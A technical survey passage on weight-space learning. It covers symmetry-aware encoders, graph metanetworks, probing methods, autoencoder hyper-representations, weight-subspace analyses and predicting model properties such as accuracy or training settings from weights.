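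On the digit INRs, Navon and colleagues compared DWSNets with the alternatives described in the previous section, giving every encoder about 550,000 parameters. Training on randomly reordered copies raised the flattened-vector score from 17.6% to 29.3%, and aligning the INRs first raised it to 59.0%, while DWSNets reached 85.7%. Alignment was also impractical at this scale, because with the default tolerance the algorithm had not finished a single pass after more than 24 hours. They instead aligned a random 1,000 INRs more loosely and used their average as the reference for the rest.

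Navon and colleagues found DWSNets difficult to train on some tasks and somewhat complicated to implement, and each DWSNet fits only one target architecture. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extended the approach to other weight spaces, including those of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes an encoder for transformers, Transformer-NFN, whose layers are equivariant to reordering attention heads and to the continuous changes of the query, key and value matrices.

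### Treating the target network as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, with no built-in order, and a neural network fits this description well. The nine-number network at the start of this report becomes a graph with five nodes: two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each of the six multipliers is assigned to an edge, and each of the three biases to a hidden or output node.

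Graph neural networks are encoders for such data, and most of them work by message passing. Each node i has a list of numbers vᵢ, and the edge from j to i has a list eᵢⱼ. One round of message passing has three steps:

1. Compute a message along each edge: mᵢⱼ = M(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ).
2. Add up the messages arriving at each node and update it: vᵢ ← U(vᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ).
3. Update each edge from the nodes at its ends: eᵢⱼ ← E(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ).

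The encoder uses the same three small trainable networks, M, U and E, at every node and edge. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so relabelling the nodes only relabels the results. After several rounds, the encoder averages the results over nodes or edges to get an embedding.

Message passing can reproduce the target network's calculation. Suppose M multiplies the sender's value by the weight on the edge, and U adds the bias and applies ReLU. If we put the value 1 on both input nodes of the nine-number network, the first round gives the hidden nodes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The second round gives the output node 1·2 − 2·1 = 0, which is the network's actual output. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) proved that graph encoders can reproduce the output of any feedforward network in this way, if the graph has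 an edge for every step of the calculation.

The rules M, U and E don't depend on the number of layers or neurons, so one encoder can process networks of different shapes. Kofinas and colleagues record each neuron's non-linear function as an extra list of numbers on its node. They represent a skip connection, which carries a value past one or more layers, as an edge with a weight of 1. They also mark each node with its layer and give every input and output node its own marker. Without these markers, the accuracy of their message-passing encoder on the digit INRs fell from 91.4% to 83.9%.

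They tested the approach on the CNN Wild Park, where DWSNets and the neural functionals of Zhou and colleagues cannot be used because the architectures vary. Their best encoder was a transformer adapted to graphs, in which every node can use information from every other node. It reached a τ of 0.817, compared with 0.719 for the layer statistics. When they removed the information about non-linear functions, τ fell to 0.728, so most of the encoder's advantage depended on this architectural information. The message-passing version's τ fell less, from 0.804 to 0.778.

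Convolutional layers are harder to represent as graphs because they slide a small filter across the image and use the same few weights at every position. Lim and colleagues give the example of a 2 × 2 filter whose four weights contribute to 1,024 values on a 32 × 32 grid. A graph of every calculation would be enormous and would change with the size of the image, so they use one node for each channel (the grid of values that a filter produces) and one edge for each weight, labelled with the weight's position in the filter. Kofinas and colleagues put the whole filter on a single edge as a list, padded with zeros so that all filters have lists of the same length. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) still follows the general rule of putting biases on nodes and weights on edges.

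For an attention layer, Lim and colleagues create a node for each coordinate of the input vectors, of the vectors used inside the heads, and of the output. Every weight is again a single edge, and extra numbers on the nodes identify which head they belong to. They tested the encoder on collections of vision transformers and other image classifiers that they had trained. Kofinas and colleagues described a similar conversion but tested only fully connected and convolutional networks. A graph encoder respects only the symmetries that relabel nodes. The invertible matrix U from the previous section can also mix the coordinates of a query continuously, so two equivalent attention layers can still get different embeddings.

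### Running the network instead of reading it

Probing avoids symmetry altogether. The encoder sends a fixed set of inputs, called probes, through the target network f and passes the outputs to a classifier C:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ))

Probing uses only a network's outputs, which are the same for all weights that compute the same function. It is therefore exactly invariant to reordering, rescaling, sign flips, changes to the query and key matrices that preserve the function, and any symmetries that nobody has discovered yet. It also needs no special mathematics for a new architecture. Kahana and colleagues compare probing to running an unknown program to find out what it does, and other encoders to inspecting the program's code.

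The probes can be learned instead of taken from real data. During training, gradient descent adjusts the probes along with the classifier, while the target networks' weights stay fixed. Backpropagation through the target network calculates how a small change to each probe would affect the prediction. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) develops encoders for recurrent networks, some of which use probes. According to Kahana and colleagues, it also shows that choosing each probe based on the network's earlier outputs can help.

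Kahana and colleagues tested whether learning the probes helps. They replaced the learned probes with random points for the INRs and with synthetic pictures that look nothing like photographs for the image classifiers, then retrained only the classifier C. The replacements did about as well overall. With 128 probes on the clothing INRs, random points scored 85.6% and learned probes 80.8%. The learned probes for image classifiers looked like fine-grained noise, and the team concluded that they were overfitting, meaning that they relied on quirks of the training networks that new networks didn't share.

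Their remedy, ProbeGen, constrains the probes. Each probe has a code zᵢ of 32 numbers, which a generator G, shared by all probes, turns into an input, pᵢ = G(zᵢ). The generator has several layers with no non-linear functions between them. For image classifiers, the layers are convolutional, which encourages neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in real pictures.

Stacking linear layers does not expand what the generator can produce, since M₃M₂M₁z equals Mz for a single matrix M. It does change which solution gradient descent reaches, and Kahana and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that this has a regularising effect, meaning it reduces overfitting. When they put non-linear functions back between the layers, the probes overfitted more and the scores fell. Probes with no generator overfitted the most. On the CNN Wild Park, 16 ProbeGen probes reached a τ of 0.926, while 128 freely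 learned ones reached 0.889.

The outputs are easier to interpret than an embedding of weights. For a digit INR, each probe is a point in the picture and the output is the brightness at that point. The 128 probes sample fewer than 20% of the image's pixels, but a person can often recognise the digit from their outputs. For image classifiers, the outputs are the probabilities given to the ten classes, and accurate networks tend to give more confident predictions. A predictor that used only the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are, reached a τ of 0.877 on the Wild Park.

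Probing misses anything in the weights that does not affect the outputs on the chosen probes, such as a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the probes, or facts about the weights themselves, such as their overall size. Probing also gives no information about a particular layer or weight. It requires inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every network, which is not true of classifiers with different classes. ProbeLog, a later search method, handles such classifiers by describing each output separately.

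Another limitation is the computing power needed for large models. Training the probes requires computing gradients through several target networks at once, which takes about as much computation as training such networks. Kahana and colleagues left large models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion for future work. ProbeX, another later method, reduces the computation by probing a single layer. Once trained, however, the probes can classify a new model without its weight file. Someone could send them to an online service and classify the model from its replies, which none of the other encoders allow.

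### Scores and computing costs

The table collects results that these groups published in 2023 and 2024. The first two score columns give accuracy on INRs, and the last two give Kendall's τ for ranking classifiers.

| Encoder | Digits | Clothing | Small CNN Zoo (grey CIFAR-10) | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| DWSNets | 85.7% | 67.1% | – | – |
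| Neural functionals (exact version) | – | – | 0.934 | – |
| Graph transformer | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph transformer with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Freely learned probes (128) | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen (128 probes) | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

Zhou and colleagues reported 92.9% on digits and 75.6% on clothing for the more efficient version of their network. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because their flattened-vector baseline also scored differently from Navon and colleagues' baseline, which suggests that the set-ups differed.

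The graph transformer with probes takes as input all the network's weights and the activations that each probe produces in every neuron. Access to the weights added little once the encoder had the probe responses, since this model clearly beat plain probing only on the digits and did worse on the clothing INRs.

The tasks partly explain this. The picture an INR produces and a classifier's test accuracy both depend only on the network's function, so both benchmarks favour methods that measure the function directly. They provide no evidence about properties that the function doesn't determine, such as which model a network descends from.

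Some of the differences also come from a shortage of training data. When Navon and colleagues trained ten INRs for each clothing picture, from different random starting points, the accuracy of DWSNets rose from 67.1% to 75.1%. This is slightly higher than the accuracy of the graph transformer with 128 probes, which had only one INR per picture.

Probing also took far less computation on these small networks. To process 64 networks with 128 probes, ProbeGen needed 0.02 billion arithmetic operations for the digit INRs and 3.41 billion for the greyscale CIFAR-10 classifiers, while the graph transformer needed 63.4 billion and 94.56 billion. A graph transformer compares the target network's neurons with one another, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the target.

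### What the encoders can represent

Building symmetry into an encoder restricts what it can compute, which might rule out something useful. Navon and colleagues partly addressed this concern in 2023 by proving that DWSNets can approximate the output of a fully connected ReLU network on any input in a bounded region. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) gives a much fuller account for fully connected target networks.

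They proved that DWSNets, both versions of the neural functionals, and the graph encoders of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues are equally expressive, meaning that a large enough version of any one can approximate whatever the others can. Their benchmark differences must therefore come from how well they train and generalise. Consistent with this, Kofinas and colleagues found that their graph transformer had a lower error than DWSNets on new INRs at points in training where the two had the same error on the training INRs.

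Dayan and colleagues then showed that this shared class of encoders can approximate any continuous property that depends only on the target's function, as accuracy does. The proof builds on the earlier result about reproducing outputs. Two networks with different functions give different outputs on some input, so an encoder that computes the output on that input can tell them apart. By a general theorem, encoders that can separate all different functions can also approximate any continuous property of them.

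The answer changes for properties of the weights that the function does not determine. One example is the rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of its non-zero singular values. Compare these two matrices between layers of four neurons:

A = [[1, 1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 1, 1]]

B = [[1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0, 1]]

A has rank 2 and B has rank 3, but in both, every row and column contains exactly two ones. If the neurons within each layer are otherwise identical, each one receives the same messages in both networks in every round, so message passing cannot distinguish the two networks. Dayan and colleagues used a pair of networks with weights of 0 and 1 in a similar way to prove that no encoder in the class can approximate every property that is invariant to neuron order.

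This failure depends on neurons being exactly alike. If all the biases within each layer differ, an encoder can in effect put the network into a canonical form by sorting its neurons by bias. Dayan and colleagues proved that encoders can then approximate any continuous property that doesn't depend on neuron order. They extended this result to transformers, and several other conditions can replace the one on biases. Ordinary training almost never produces exact ties, but heavy quantisation makes them more likely, so the failure may matter for some of the quantised copies in public repositories.

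These theorems show that a suitable encoder exists, but not that training will find it or how many example networks that would take. Enforcing symmetry less strictly may also help. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) relaxed the requirement of exact equivariance and reported good trade-offs between symmetry preservation and expressive power.

The theory has led to one practical improvement, in editing INRs. An encoder that outputs new weights normally produces a network of the same size as its input. Dayan and colleagues proved that the edited function may be too complex for a network of that size. They changed the encoder to output eight networks and averaged their results. When thickening MNIST digits, this cut the mean squared error from 0.0196 to 0.0106 for Lim and colleagues' graph encoder, and from 0.0229 to 0.0136 for DWSNets. The best earlier method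 had an error of 0.0160.

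## Can representations of models be learned without labels?

Self-supervised methods train an encoder on weights alone, so they can learn from networks whose accuracy or training data nobody recorded. To test the encoder, researchers freeze it and fit a simple predictor from its embeddings to a known property. Only this step needs labels, and the same embeddings can be used to predict many properties. The embeddings can predict these properties, but simple weight statistics often do so just as well.

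### Compressing weights and rebuilding them

Schürholt and colleagues called their 2021 embeddings hyper-representations. The embeddings come from an autoencoder. Its encoder g compresses a network's flattened weights w into a shorter vector, z = g(w), and its decoder h estimates the original weights from that vector, ŵ = h(z). Training minimises the squared error ‖w − ŵ‖² over the zoo. Since z is shorter than w, the encoder cannot copy the weights and has to use regularities that the networks share.

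The encoder and decoder are both transformers that process a network as a sequence of tokens, each holding one neuron's weights. An extra token, which holds no weights, gathers information from the others, and the encoder compresses that token's final state into the representation z.

Squared error treats two orderings of the same neurons as different networks. To counter this, the team added a contrastive term. It makes two altered copies, or views, of every network in a batch by reordering neurons and sometimes setting a random stretch of weights to zero. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is:

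−log [ exp(sim(i, j)/T) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k)/T) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings after a small extra network has transformed them, T is a constant, and the sum covers every view except i itself. For example, two networks give four views. If T = 0.5 and view i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to both views of the other network, the loss is about 0.34, compared with 1.10 if all three similarities were equal. Training therefore moves the embeddings of copies of the same network closer together and those of different networks farther apart.

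The full objective is a weighted sum of the two terms. The altered copies also prevent overfitting. On unseen networks from the Tetris zoo, the R² of the rebuilt weights was 0.49 without altered copies, 0.73 with reordering, and 0.84 with both reordering and erasing.

### Rebuilding a network and classifying it need different information

Results on the same zoo show a trade-off between the two terms. The table gives R² on unseen networks for the rebuilt weights and for linear predictions of test accuracy and the number of passes through the training data (epochs).

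| Embedding | Rebuilt weights | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.689 |
| Contrast only | – | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.970 | 0.902 |
| Layer statistics | – | 0.964 | 0.869 |

The embedding that rebuilt the weights best was the worst at predicting accuracy. Neuron order probably explains part of this. A decoder can reproduce the original weights only if the embedding z encodes the order of the neurons, which takes about 118 bits for a layer of 32 neurons. Those bits don't help to predict accuracy, and an embedding that is perfectly invariant to neuron order doesn't contain them.

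A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a working network either. Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues (2022), in *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models*, found that networks decoded from the original hyper-representations performed at about chance. The squared error weighted all parameters equally, so the autoencoder reconstructed layers with small weights poorly. Suppose the weights of one layer have a standard deviation of 1 and those of another 0.05. An error of 0.05 per weight is negligible in the first layer but as large as the standard deviation in the second, and it adds the same amount to the loss in both. For networks trained to read house numbers, the decoder produced nearly constant values in two layers.

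Dividing each layer's squared error by the variance of that layer's weights made the decoded networks work. Their accuracy fell only when more than 10% noise was added to the embeddings, and it changed smoothly along straight lines between the embeddings of different networks. But the embeddings occupy only parts of a spherical shell, so points drawn uniformly from the space rarely decode to useful networks.

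Classification does not require most of this detail. On the four parts of the Small CNN Zoo, linear predictors explained 91–96% of the variation in the networks' accuracy from hyper-representations and 79–83% from layer statistics. Some of that gap may come from using a linear predictor, since Unterthiner and colleagues' decision trees did much better with similar statistics. The hyper-representations had also lost some information. A linear classifier identified the networks' initialisation method with 91–96% accuracy from the raw weights, compared with 81–87% from the hyper-representations.

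### SANE: encoding large networks in pieces

A hyper-representation encoder takes in the whole network at once, so larger networks need more memory, and all networks must have the same number of weights. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, removed both restrictions with SANE, short for Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings. It has four steps:

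1. Standardise the weights in each layer, and align the network's neurons with those of a fixed reference network by the matching method of *Git Re-Basin*.
2. Arrange each layer as a matrix with one row per output channel, and cut the rows into tokens of 288 weights, padding with zeros where necessary. Label each token with its layer and its position.
3. Train a transformer autoencoder on random windows of, for example, 256 consecutive tokens, using both reconstruction and contrast. The encoder compresses each token to 128 numbers.
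4. To embed a whole network, encode it window by window, with some neighbouring tokens for context, and average all the token embeddings.

A convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 4,608 weights per row, which become 16 tokens, or 8,192 for the whole layer. A ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, becomes roughly 50,000 tokens. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which would take 2.5 billion comparisons for the full sequence but only about 13 million if it is split into 195 separate windows of 256 tokens. Training memory depends on the size of the window, not the size of the target network. Networks of different architectures become sequences of different lengths.

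Alignment cut the reconstruction error on unseen networks from 0.167 to 0.082. The next table compares linear predictions of accuracy, again by R². A negative value means the predictor did worse than always guessing the average.

| Zoo | Raw weights | Layer statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, MNIST digits | 0.965 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Small networks, house numbers | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
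| Small networks, CIFAR-10 | −7.580 | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| Small networks, STL-10 photographs | −18.818 | 0.919 | 0.305 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | – | 0.802 | 0.795 |

SANE makes networks of this size manageable, but it has no clear advantage over the statistics in prediction. It roughly matches them on three of these zoos, and does worse on CIFAR-10 and much worse on STL-10.

Working in windows prevents the encoder from relating distant layers. Schürholt and colleagues tried windows of 32 to 2,048 tokens and saw little difference in training loss. They suggest that either 2,048 tokens are still too few to give a ResNet's weights enough context, or context matters less than they had assumed. Encoding the full sequence at once after training on short windows doubled the reconstruction error.

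Averaging the token embeddings discards more information. On the MNIST zoo, R² for predicting the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy) was 0.461 with all the embeddings and 0.402 with their average. The loss could be more serious for a small, local change to a large network. If one of 50,000 embeddings changes, the average moves by only 1/50,000 of that change, so an alteration confined to a few neurons could easily be too small to detect in the average.

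SANE in effect produces two embeddings. The decoder needs the full sequence, which for a ResNet-18 has about 6.4 million numbers, more than half as many as the network has weights. The predictor uses the average of that sequence, which has 128 numbers. The 0.795 in the table measures how well those 128 numbers predict accuracy, but they don't contain enough information to rebuild the network.

Sampling new networks tests the full sequence. ResNet-18s decoded from sampled embeddings reached 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without further training, compared with 10% for guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, they reached 11.1%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The team kept the best of many samples and passed some images through the networks to set their normalisation layers, so these figures do not depend on the weights alone.

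SANE trained on ResNet-18s can also embed other architectures. Across image classifiers of several sizes, the spread of its token embeddings rose with accuracy, but the team notes that deeper networks tend both to be more accurate and to have more layers with a large spread. The spread may therefore partly reflect depth. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) extends SANE, with significant modifications, to varied models from Hugging Face. WeightCLIP, a later method, aligns models with datasets.

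### Do trained models occupy a low-dimensional region?

Compression works only if trained networks share some structure. A common explanation is that they occupy a small, low-dimensional part of weight space. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) calls this "an underlying structural fact".

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual test of whether a large collection of weight vectors lies close to a low-dimensional flat region. It subtracts the average from the vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most, the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first few of these directions, called components, hold nearly all the variance, the collection is close to such a region. Suppose four networks with two weights each lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) after we subtract the average. The squared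 distances along the first axis add up to 18 and those along the second to 2, so the first component holds 90% of the variance.

This test has two weaknesses. A direction in which the weights vary little may still be essential to the function the network computes. PCA also finds only flat regions, so it divides the variance of points spread evenly around a circle equally between two components, even though the circle is a one-dimensional curve.

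In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim of this kind, that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of task or starting point. They base this on an analysis of more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers and 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. For the adapters, they report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information.

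These directions describe the rows or columns of a layer's weight matrix, not whole models. In its simplest form, the method stacks one layer's rows (or columns) from all the models, subtracts their average and applies PCA. Sixteen directions reduce each row of a 768 × 768 matrix from 768 numbers to 16, but the layer still needs 768 × 16 = 12,288 coefficients for each model. Compressing both rows and columns would reduce this to 16 × 16 = 256.

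The shared directions hold much of what these models need to perform their tasks. The strongest evidence comes from rebuilding models that were not used to find the directions. Five such vision transformers averaged 87.8% accuracy when rebuilt from 16 directions, compared with 91.3% for the originals. The team also trained a vision transformer on new tasks by adjusting about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. It reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for full training, and 90.1% on a flower dataset, compared with 98.8%. For the Mistral adapters, the leftover directions worked far worse than the leading ones.

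It is less certain that independently trained models converge to these shared directions. Fifty of the models were fine-tunes of LLaMA3-8B, and the method removes an average row, not the base model. If we gave it fifty identical copies of one model, it would find directions that fit all fifty equally well. Some of the structure the fine-tunes share may therefore come from their common base.

Kaushik and colleagues partly address this with nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. When they rebuilt models using directions found without the target model, accuracy averaged 77.9%, close to the original 81.0%. But they applied PCA to individual filters. A 3 × 3 filter has nine numbers, so any collection of them fits in nine dimensions, and each rebuilt model kept up to 2.1 million coefficients. This shows that filters in different networks resemble one another,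 which is much weaker than showing that whole networks lie in a small region.

The team's mathematical analysis shows when a shared subspace can be estimated reliably from a limited number of tasks but, as they state, does not prove that a low-dimensional one exists.

### A weight space of faces

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to whole LoRA adapters and called the resulting space weights2weights. They trained about 65,000 adapters for one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each adapter contains 99,648 numbers and teaches the generator one face, using ten synthetic pictures based on a single celebrity portrait.

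PCA works without labels, but finding a meaningful direction in the space requires them. The team took yes-or-no labels for the portraits, such as whether the person has a beard, and used least squares to fit a direction n that separates the adapters with the attribute from those without it. Adding a multiple of n to an adapter's weights θ produces a new adapter, θ + αn, which generates the face with the attribute in every picture. Users preferred these edits to those of Concept Sliders, a rival method, in 71.6% of comparisons. The same direction works for many faces, which is good evidence that the adapters encode such attributes in a consistent, roughly linear way. Attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, remain partly entangled, though less so as the number of adapters grows.

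They chose the number of components for each task by what worked. For editing, 1,000 were best. With 100, the "goatee" direction relied on irrelevant cues such as skin colour, and with 10,000 it also altered clothes and eye colour. To reproduce a new person's face from one photograph, they adjusted only the component coefficients, and 1,000 were too few to give a consistent identity. They used 10,000 instead, and the resulting faces scored 0.64 for similarity to the real person, compared with 0.43 for ordinary adapter training on one photograph and 0.69 on several. Recognising an attribute therefore takes far fewer dimensions than rebuilding an individual, and even 10,000 is only about a tenth of the adapter's size.

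### What a nonlinear latent space adds

Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, asked whether an autoencoder improves on raw weights for the same adapters. They trained a SANE-style model, without a contrastive term, on about 5,700 of them. Each adapter's embedding, or latent code, has 312 × 256 = 79,872 numbers, only 20% fewer than the adapter itself. They tried several operations on both the latent codes and the raw weights.

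Editing worked about equally well in the latent space and on the raw weights. In both, moving along a direction fitted to the label "bald" gradually removed a person's hair, and interpolating between two people gave a smooth series of valid faces. Sampling from the latent space produced coherent, varied new faces, as weights2weights had already done with raw weights.

The latent space did tolerate noise better than weight space. The team added random noise scaled to the spread of each space. At 0.75 times the spread, most adapters perturbed in weight space produced textures instead of faces, while those perturbed in latent space still produced recognisable people. Some of this robustness is expected, because the decoder has learned to output adapters like those in its training set. Also, noise at the same fraction of the spread does not change the adapter by the same amount in both spaces.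 The result is still useful for searching or sampling the latent space without leaving the region of working adapters.

The drawback of this tolerance is that encoding and decoding an adapter once, even without an edit, visibly alters the picture. After ten rounds of encoding and decoding, faces were still recognisable, but the R² between the original and rebuilt weights had fallen to about 0.945, and the loss per round was growing.

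The autoencoder also did not reveal a small number of dominant dimensions. The leading component of the latent codes holds 3.1% of their variance, the top ten hold 11.9%, and the top 256 hold only 40.9%. The three projects counted different things:

| Study | What PCA compares | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Rows or columns within one layer | 16 per layer | 87.8% accuracy instead of 91.3% on unseen vision transformers |
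| Dravid and colleagues | Whole adapters | 1,000 or 10,000 | Enough to edit attributes, or to reproduce a face |
| Grävinghoff and colleagues | Latent codes of whole adapters | 256 | 40.9% of the variance |

The 40.9% figure counts against the simple idea that a handful of directions describes a model, but it does not refute the low-dimensional claim. The adapters could lie on a curved surface that PCA cannot detect, and nothing in the training encouraged the autoencoder to concentrate variance in a few directions. Sampling from those 256 components also still gave clearly distinct people. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that related models vary in a structured way and that a few hundred or thousand directions are enough for some purposes.

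### Several adapters for the same person

The 64,974 face adapters represent only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters each. Grävinghoff and colleagues split their sample by adapter, not by person, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. Their training set held about 8.8% of all adapters. If a person has six adapters and one is in the test set, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set.

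This matters most for the attribute scores. The team measured each direction by its AUROC on test adapters, and a direction can score well partly because it reflects features of people who also appear in the training set. They acknowledge that this makes the scores optimistic. The problem is worse because they fitted each direction using only about 5,700 adapters, each with 79,872 numbers. With so many more numbers per adapter than adapters, countless directions fit the training labels perfectly, and some may rely on features of particular people. The size of the bias is unknown, but it may be modest because each adapter was trained on a single portrait, and two portraits of one celebrity can look very different.

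The split has less effect on the comparison between raw weights and latent codes, since both used the same adapters. It could still favour the autoencoder in the noise test if the people tested were also in its training set. Dravid and colleagues avoided this problem in their editing tests by holding out 100 people and all of their roughly 1,000 adapters. Repeating the latent-space experiments with such a split would show whether the attribute directions and the tolerance to noise extend to new people.

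## Which properties of a model can be predicted from its weights?

Researchers have tried to predict how accurate a model is, which settings its developer used and what data it learned from. For each property, a predictor can score well for more than one reason. A predictor of accuracy might use features of the weights that make a network work well, or it might only detect a learning rate or length of training that tends to give good results. In the second case, it would fail on networks that were all trained the same way.

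### The accuracy of small image classifiers

For each of the four datasets in the Small CNN Zoo, Unterthiner and colleagues fitted predictors to 15,000 networks and tested them on the remaining 15,000 or so. The table gives the R² of their decision-tree predictors for each type of input.

| Input | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 (grey) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
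| Final layer's weights | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Statistics of the whole vector | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Statistics of each layer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Training settings, no weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate only | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The final layer's 170 weights predict accuracy almost as well as all 4,970. The layer statistics predict it better than the full weights they are computed from, presumably because a predictor learns more easily from 56 informative numbers than from thousands.

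Many of these networks learned nothing. On three of the four datasets, the most common test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer is below 0.1 in the networks near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Biases in this zoo start at zero, so this maximum partly measures how far training moved the network from its starting point. Some of the R² therefore comes from identifying failed runs, which is easier than ranking good ones.

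The networks in this zoo also did not overfit, so their training and test accuracies are nearly equal. The results therefore show that it is possible to predict from the weights whether training worked, but leave open whether it is possible to predict how well a network generalises to new data.

A predictor fitted to one dataset's networks could also rank another's by accuracy. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.60 (fitted on house numbers, tested on digits) to 0.80 (fitted on digits, tested on CIFAR-10), so the predictors ordered 80–90% of pairs correctly. Their accuracy estimates were often far off, because a typical digit classifier is more accurate than the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the zoo.

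Unterthiner and colleagues then applied a predictor trained on the CIFAR-10 part of the zoo to 216 much larger ResNets from another group's collection, using only the statistics of the final layer. For the three widths of ResNet, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, which means the predictor ranked 64–80% of pairs correctly. Its predictions agreed slightly better with the ResNets' training accuracy than with their test accuracy, as expected of a predictor trained without any overfitted networks.

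### Accuracy from the spectrum of a layer

These predictors need thousands of networks with known accuracies. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used formulas that need none. Their method works on one model at a time:

1. Compute the singular values of each layer's weight matrix and square them. Call the squares λ.
2. Make a histogram of the λ values. In well-trained networks, the frequency of large values roughly follows a power law, λ^−α.
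3. Fit the exponent α for each layer. If α is 2, doubling λ makes a value four times rarer, and if α is 4, sixteen times rarer. A small α therefore means that a layer has some directions far stronger than the rest.
4. Average α·log λ_max over the layers, where λ_max is a layer's largest λ. They call the result "weighted alpha".

Weighted alpha combines the shape of the spectrum (α) with its scale (λ_max). A theory that Martin and Mahoney adapted from statistical physics predicts that better models have smaller values of α, typically near 2. The spectrum of a random matrix does not follow a power law, so a large α suggests that a layer has learned little.

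Martin and colleagues compared weighted alpha with the published accuracies of well-known image classifiers. In a series of 19 ResNets, weighted alpha accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 74% for the average of log λ_max alone. In a series of six VGG models, the simpler measure did better, with 98% against 92%. These figures describe how well a straight line fits the models it was fitted to, not how well it predicts the accuracy of new ones. Two of the other series had only four and five models. The most accurate model in a series was also the deepest. Depth alone would have been a useful baseline, since it can be read from a model's configuration file.

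Weighted alpha misranked two language models with the same architecture. According to Martin and colleagues, OpenAI trained the original GPT on a deficient dataset and GPT2-small on a larger and better one. Weighted alpha should be lower for the better model, but it was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Measures of the overall size of the weights also ranked GPT as better, because many of its layers had unusually small weights. Many of GPT's exponents were unusually large, so the exponents alone correctly indicated that it was poorly trained. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend weighted alpha for ranking well-trained models and plain α for detecting poorly trained ones. A user who knows nothing about a model's training may not know which to use.

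### Optimiser, initialisation and dataset

Eilertsen and colleagues randomly chose the settings of their 16,000 classifiers from five datasets, three optimisers, four activation functions (the non-linear steps) and four ways of setting the initial weights. They then trained other classifiers to identify these settings. Their test on whole networks used a single architecture with 92,868 weights. After removing failed runs, they had 1,758 networks for training and 880 for testing. A deep classifier given the raw weights identified every setting they tried with fairly high accuracy, except batch size (the number of examples in each training step). A linear classifier given 480 layer statistics did nearly as well for the dataset, optimiser and activation function.

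The settings can be detected in different parts of the network. The linear classifier identified the optimiser mainly from the biases of the convolutional layers. For the dataset, it relied most on the first layer's filters, which respond to edges and so reflect the kind of images in the training data. The initialisation affects weights throughout the network, and a classifier could identify it from any 5,000 consecutive weights, on average about 5% of the total. In these networks, initialisation, activation function and optimiser were generally easier to identify than the dataset.

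Accuracy in identifying a network's training dataset also depends on the number of candidates. *MLDS* (2021) reports tests on classes of 1,000 networks, with each class trained on the output of one simple machine. With five machines to choose from, a small neural network identified the right one 99–100% of the time. With 100 machines, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 3% for a decision tree and 1% for guessing.

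Eilertsen and colleagues point out that such predictions can leak private information. A developer who publishes weights may also disclose training details that are missing from the model card.

### What an adapter was trained on

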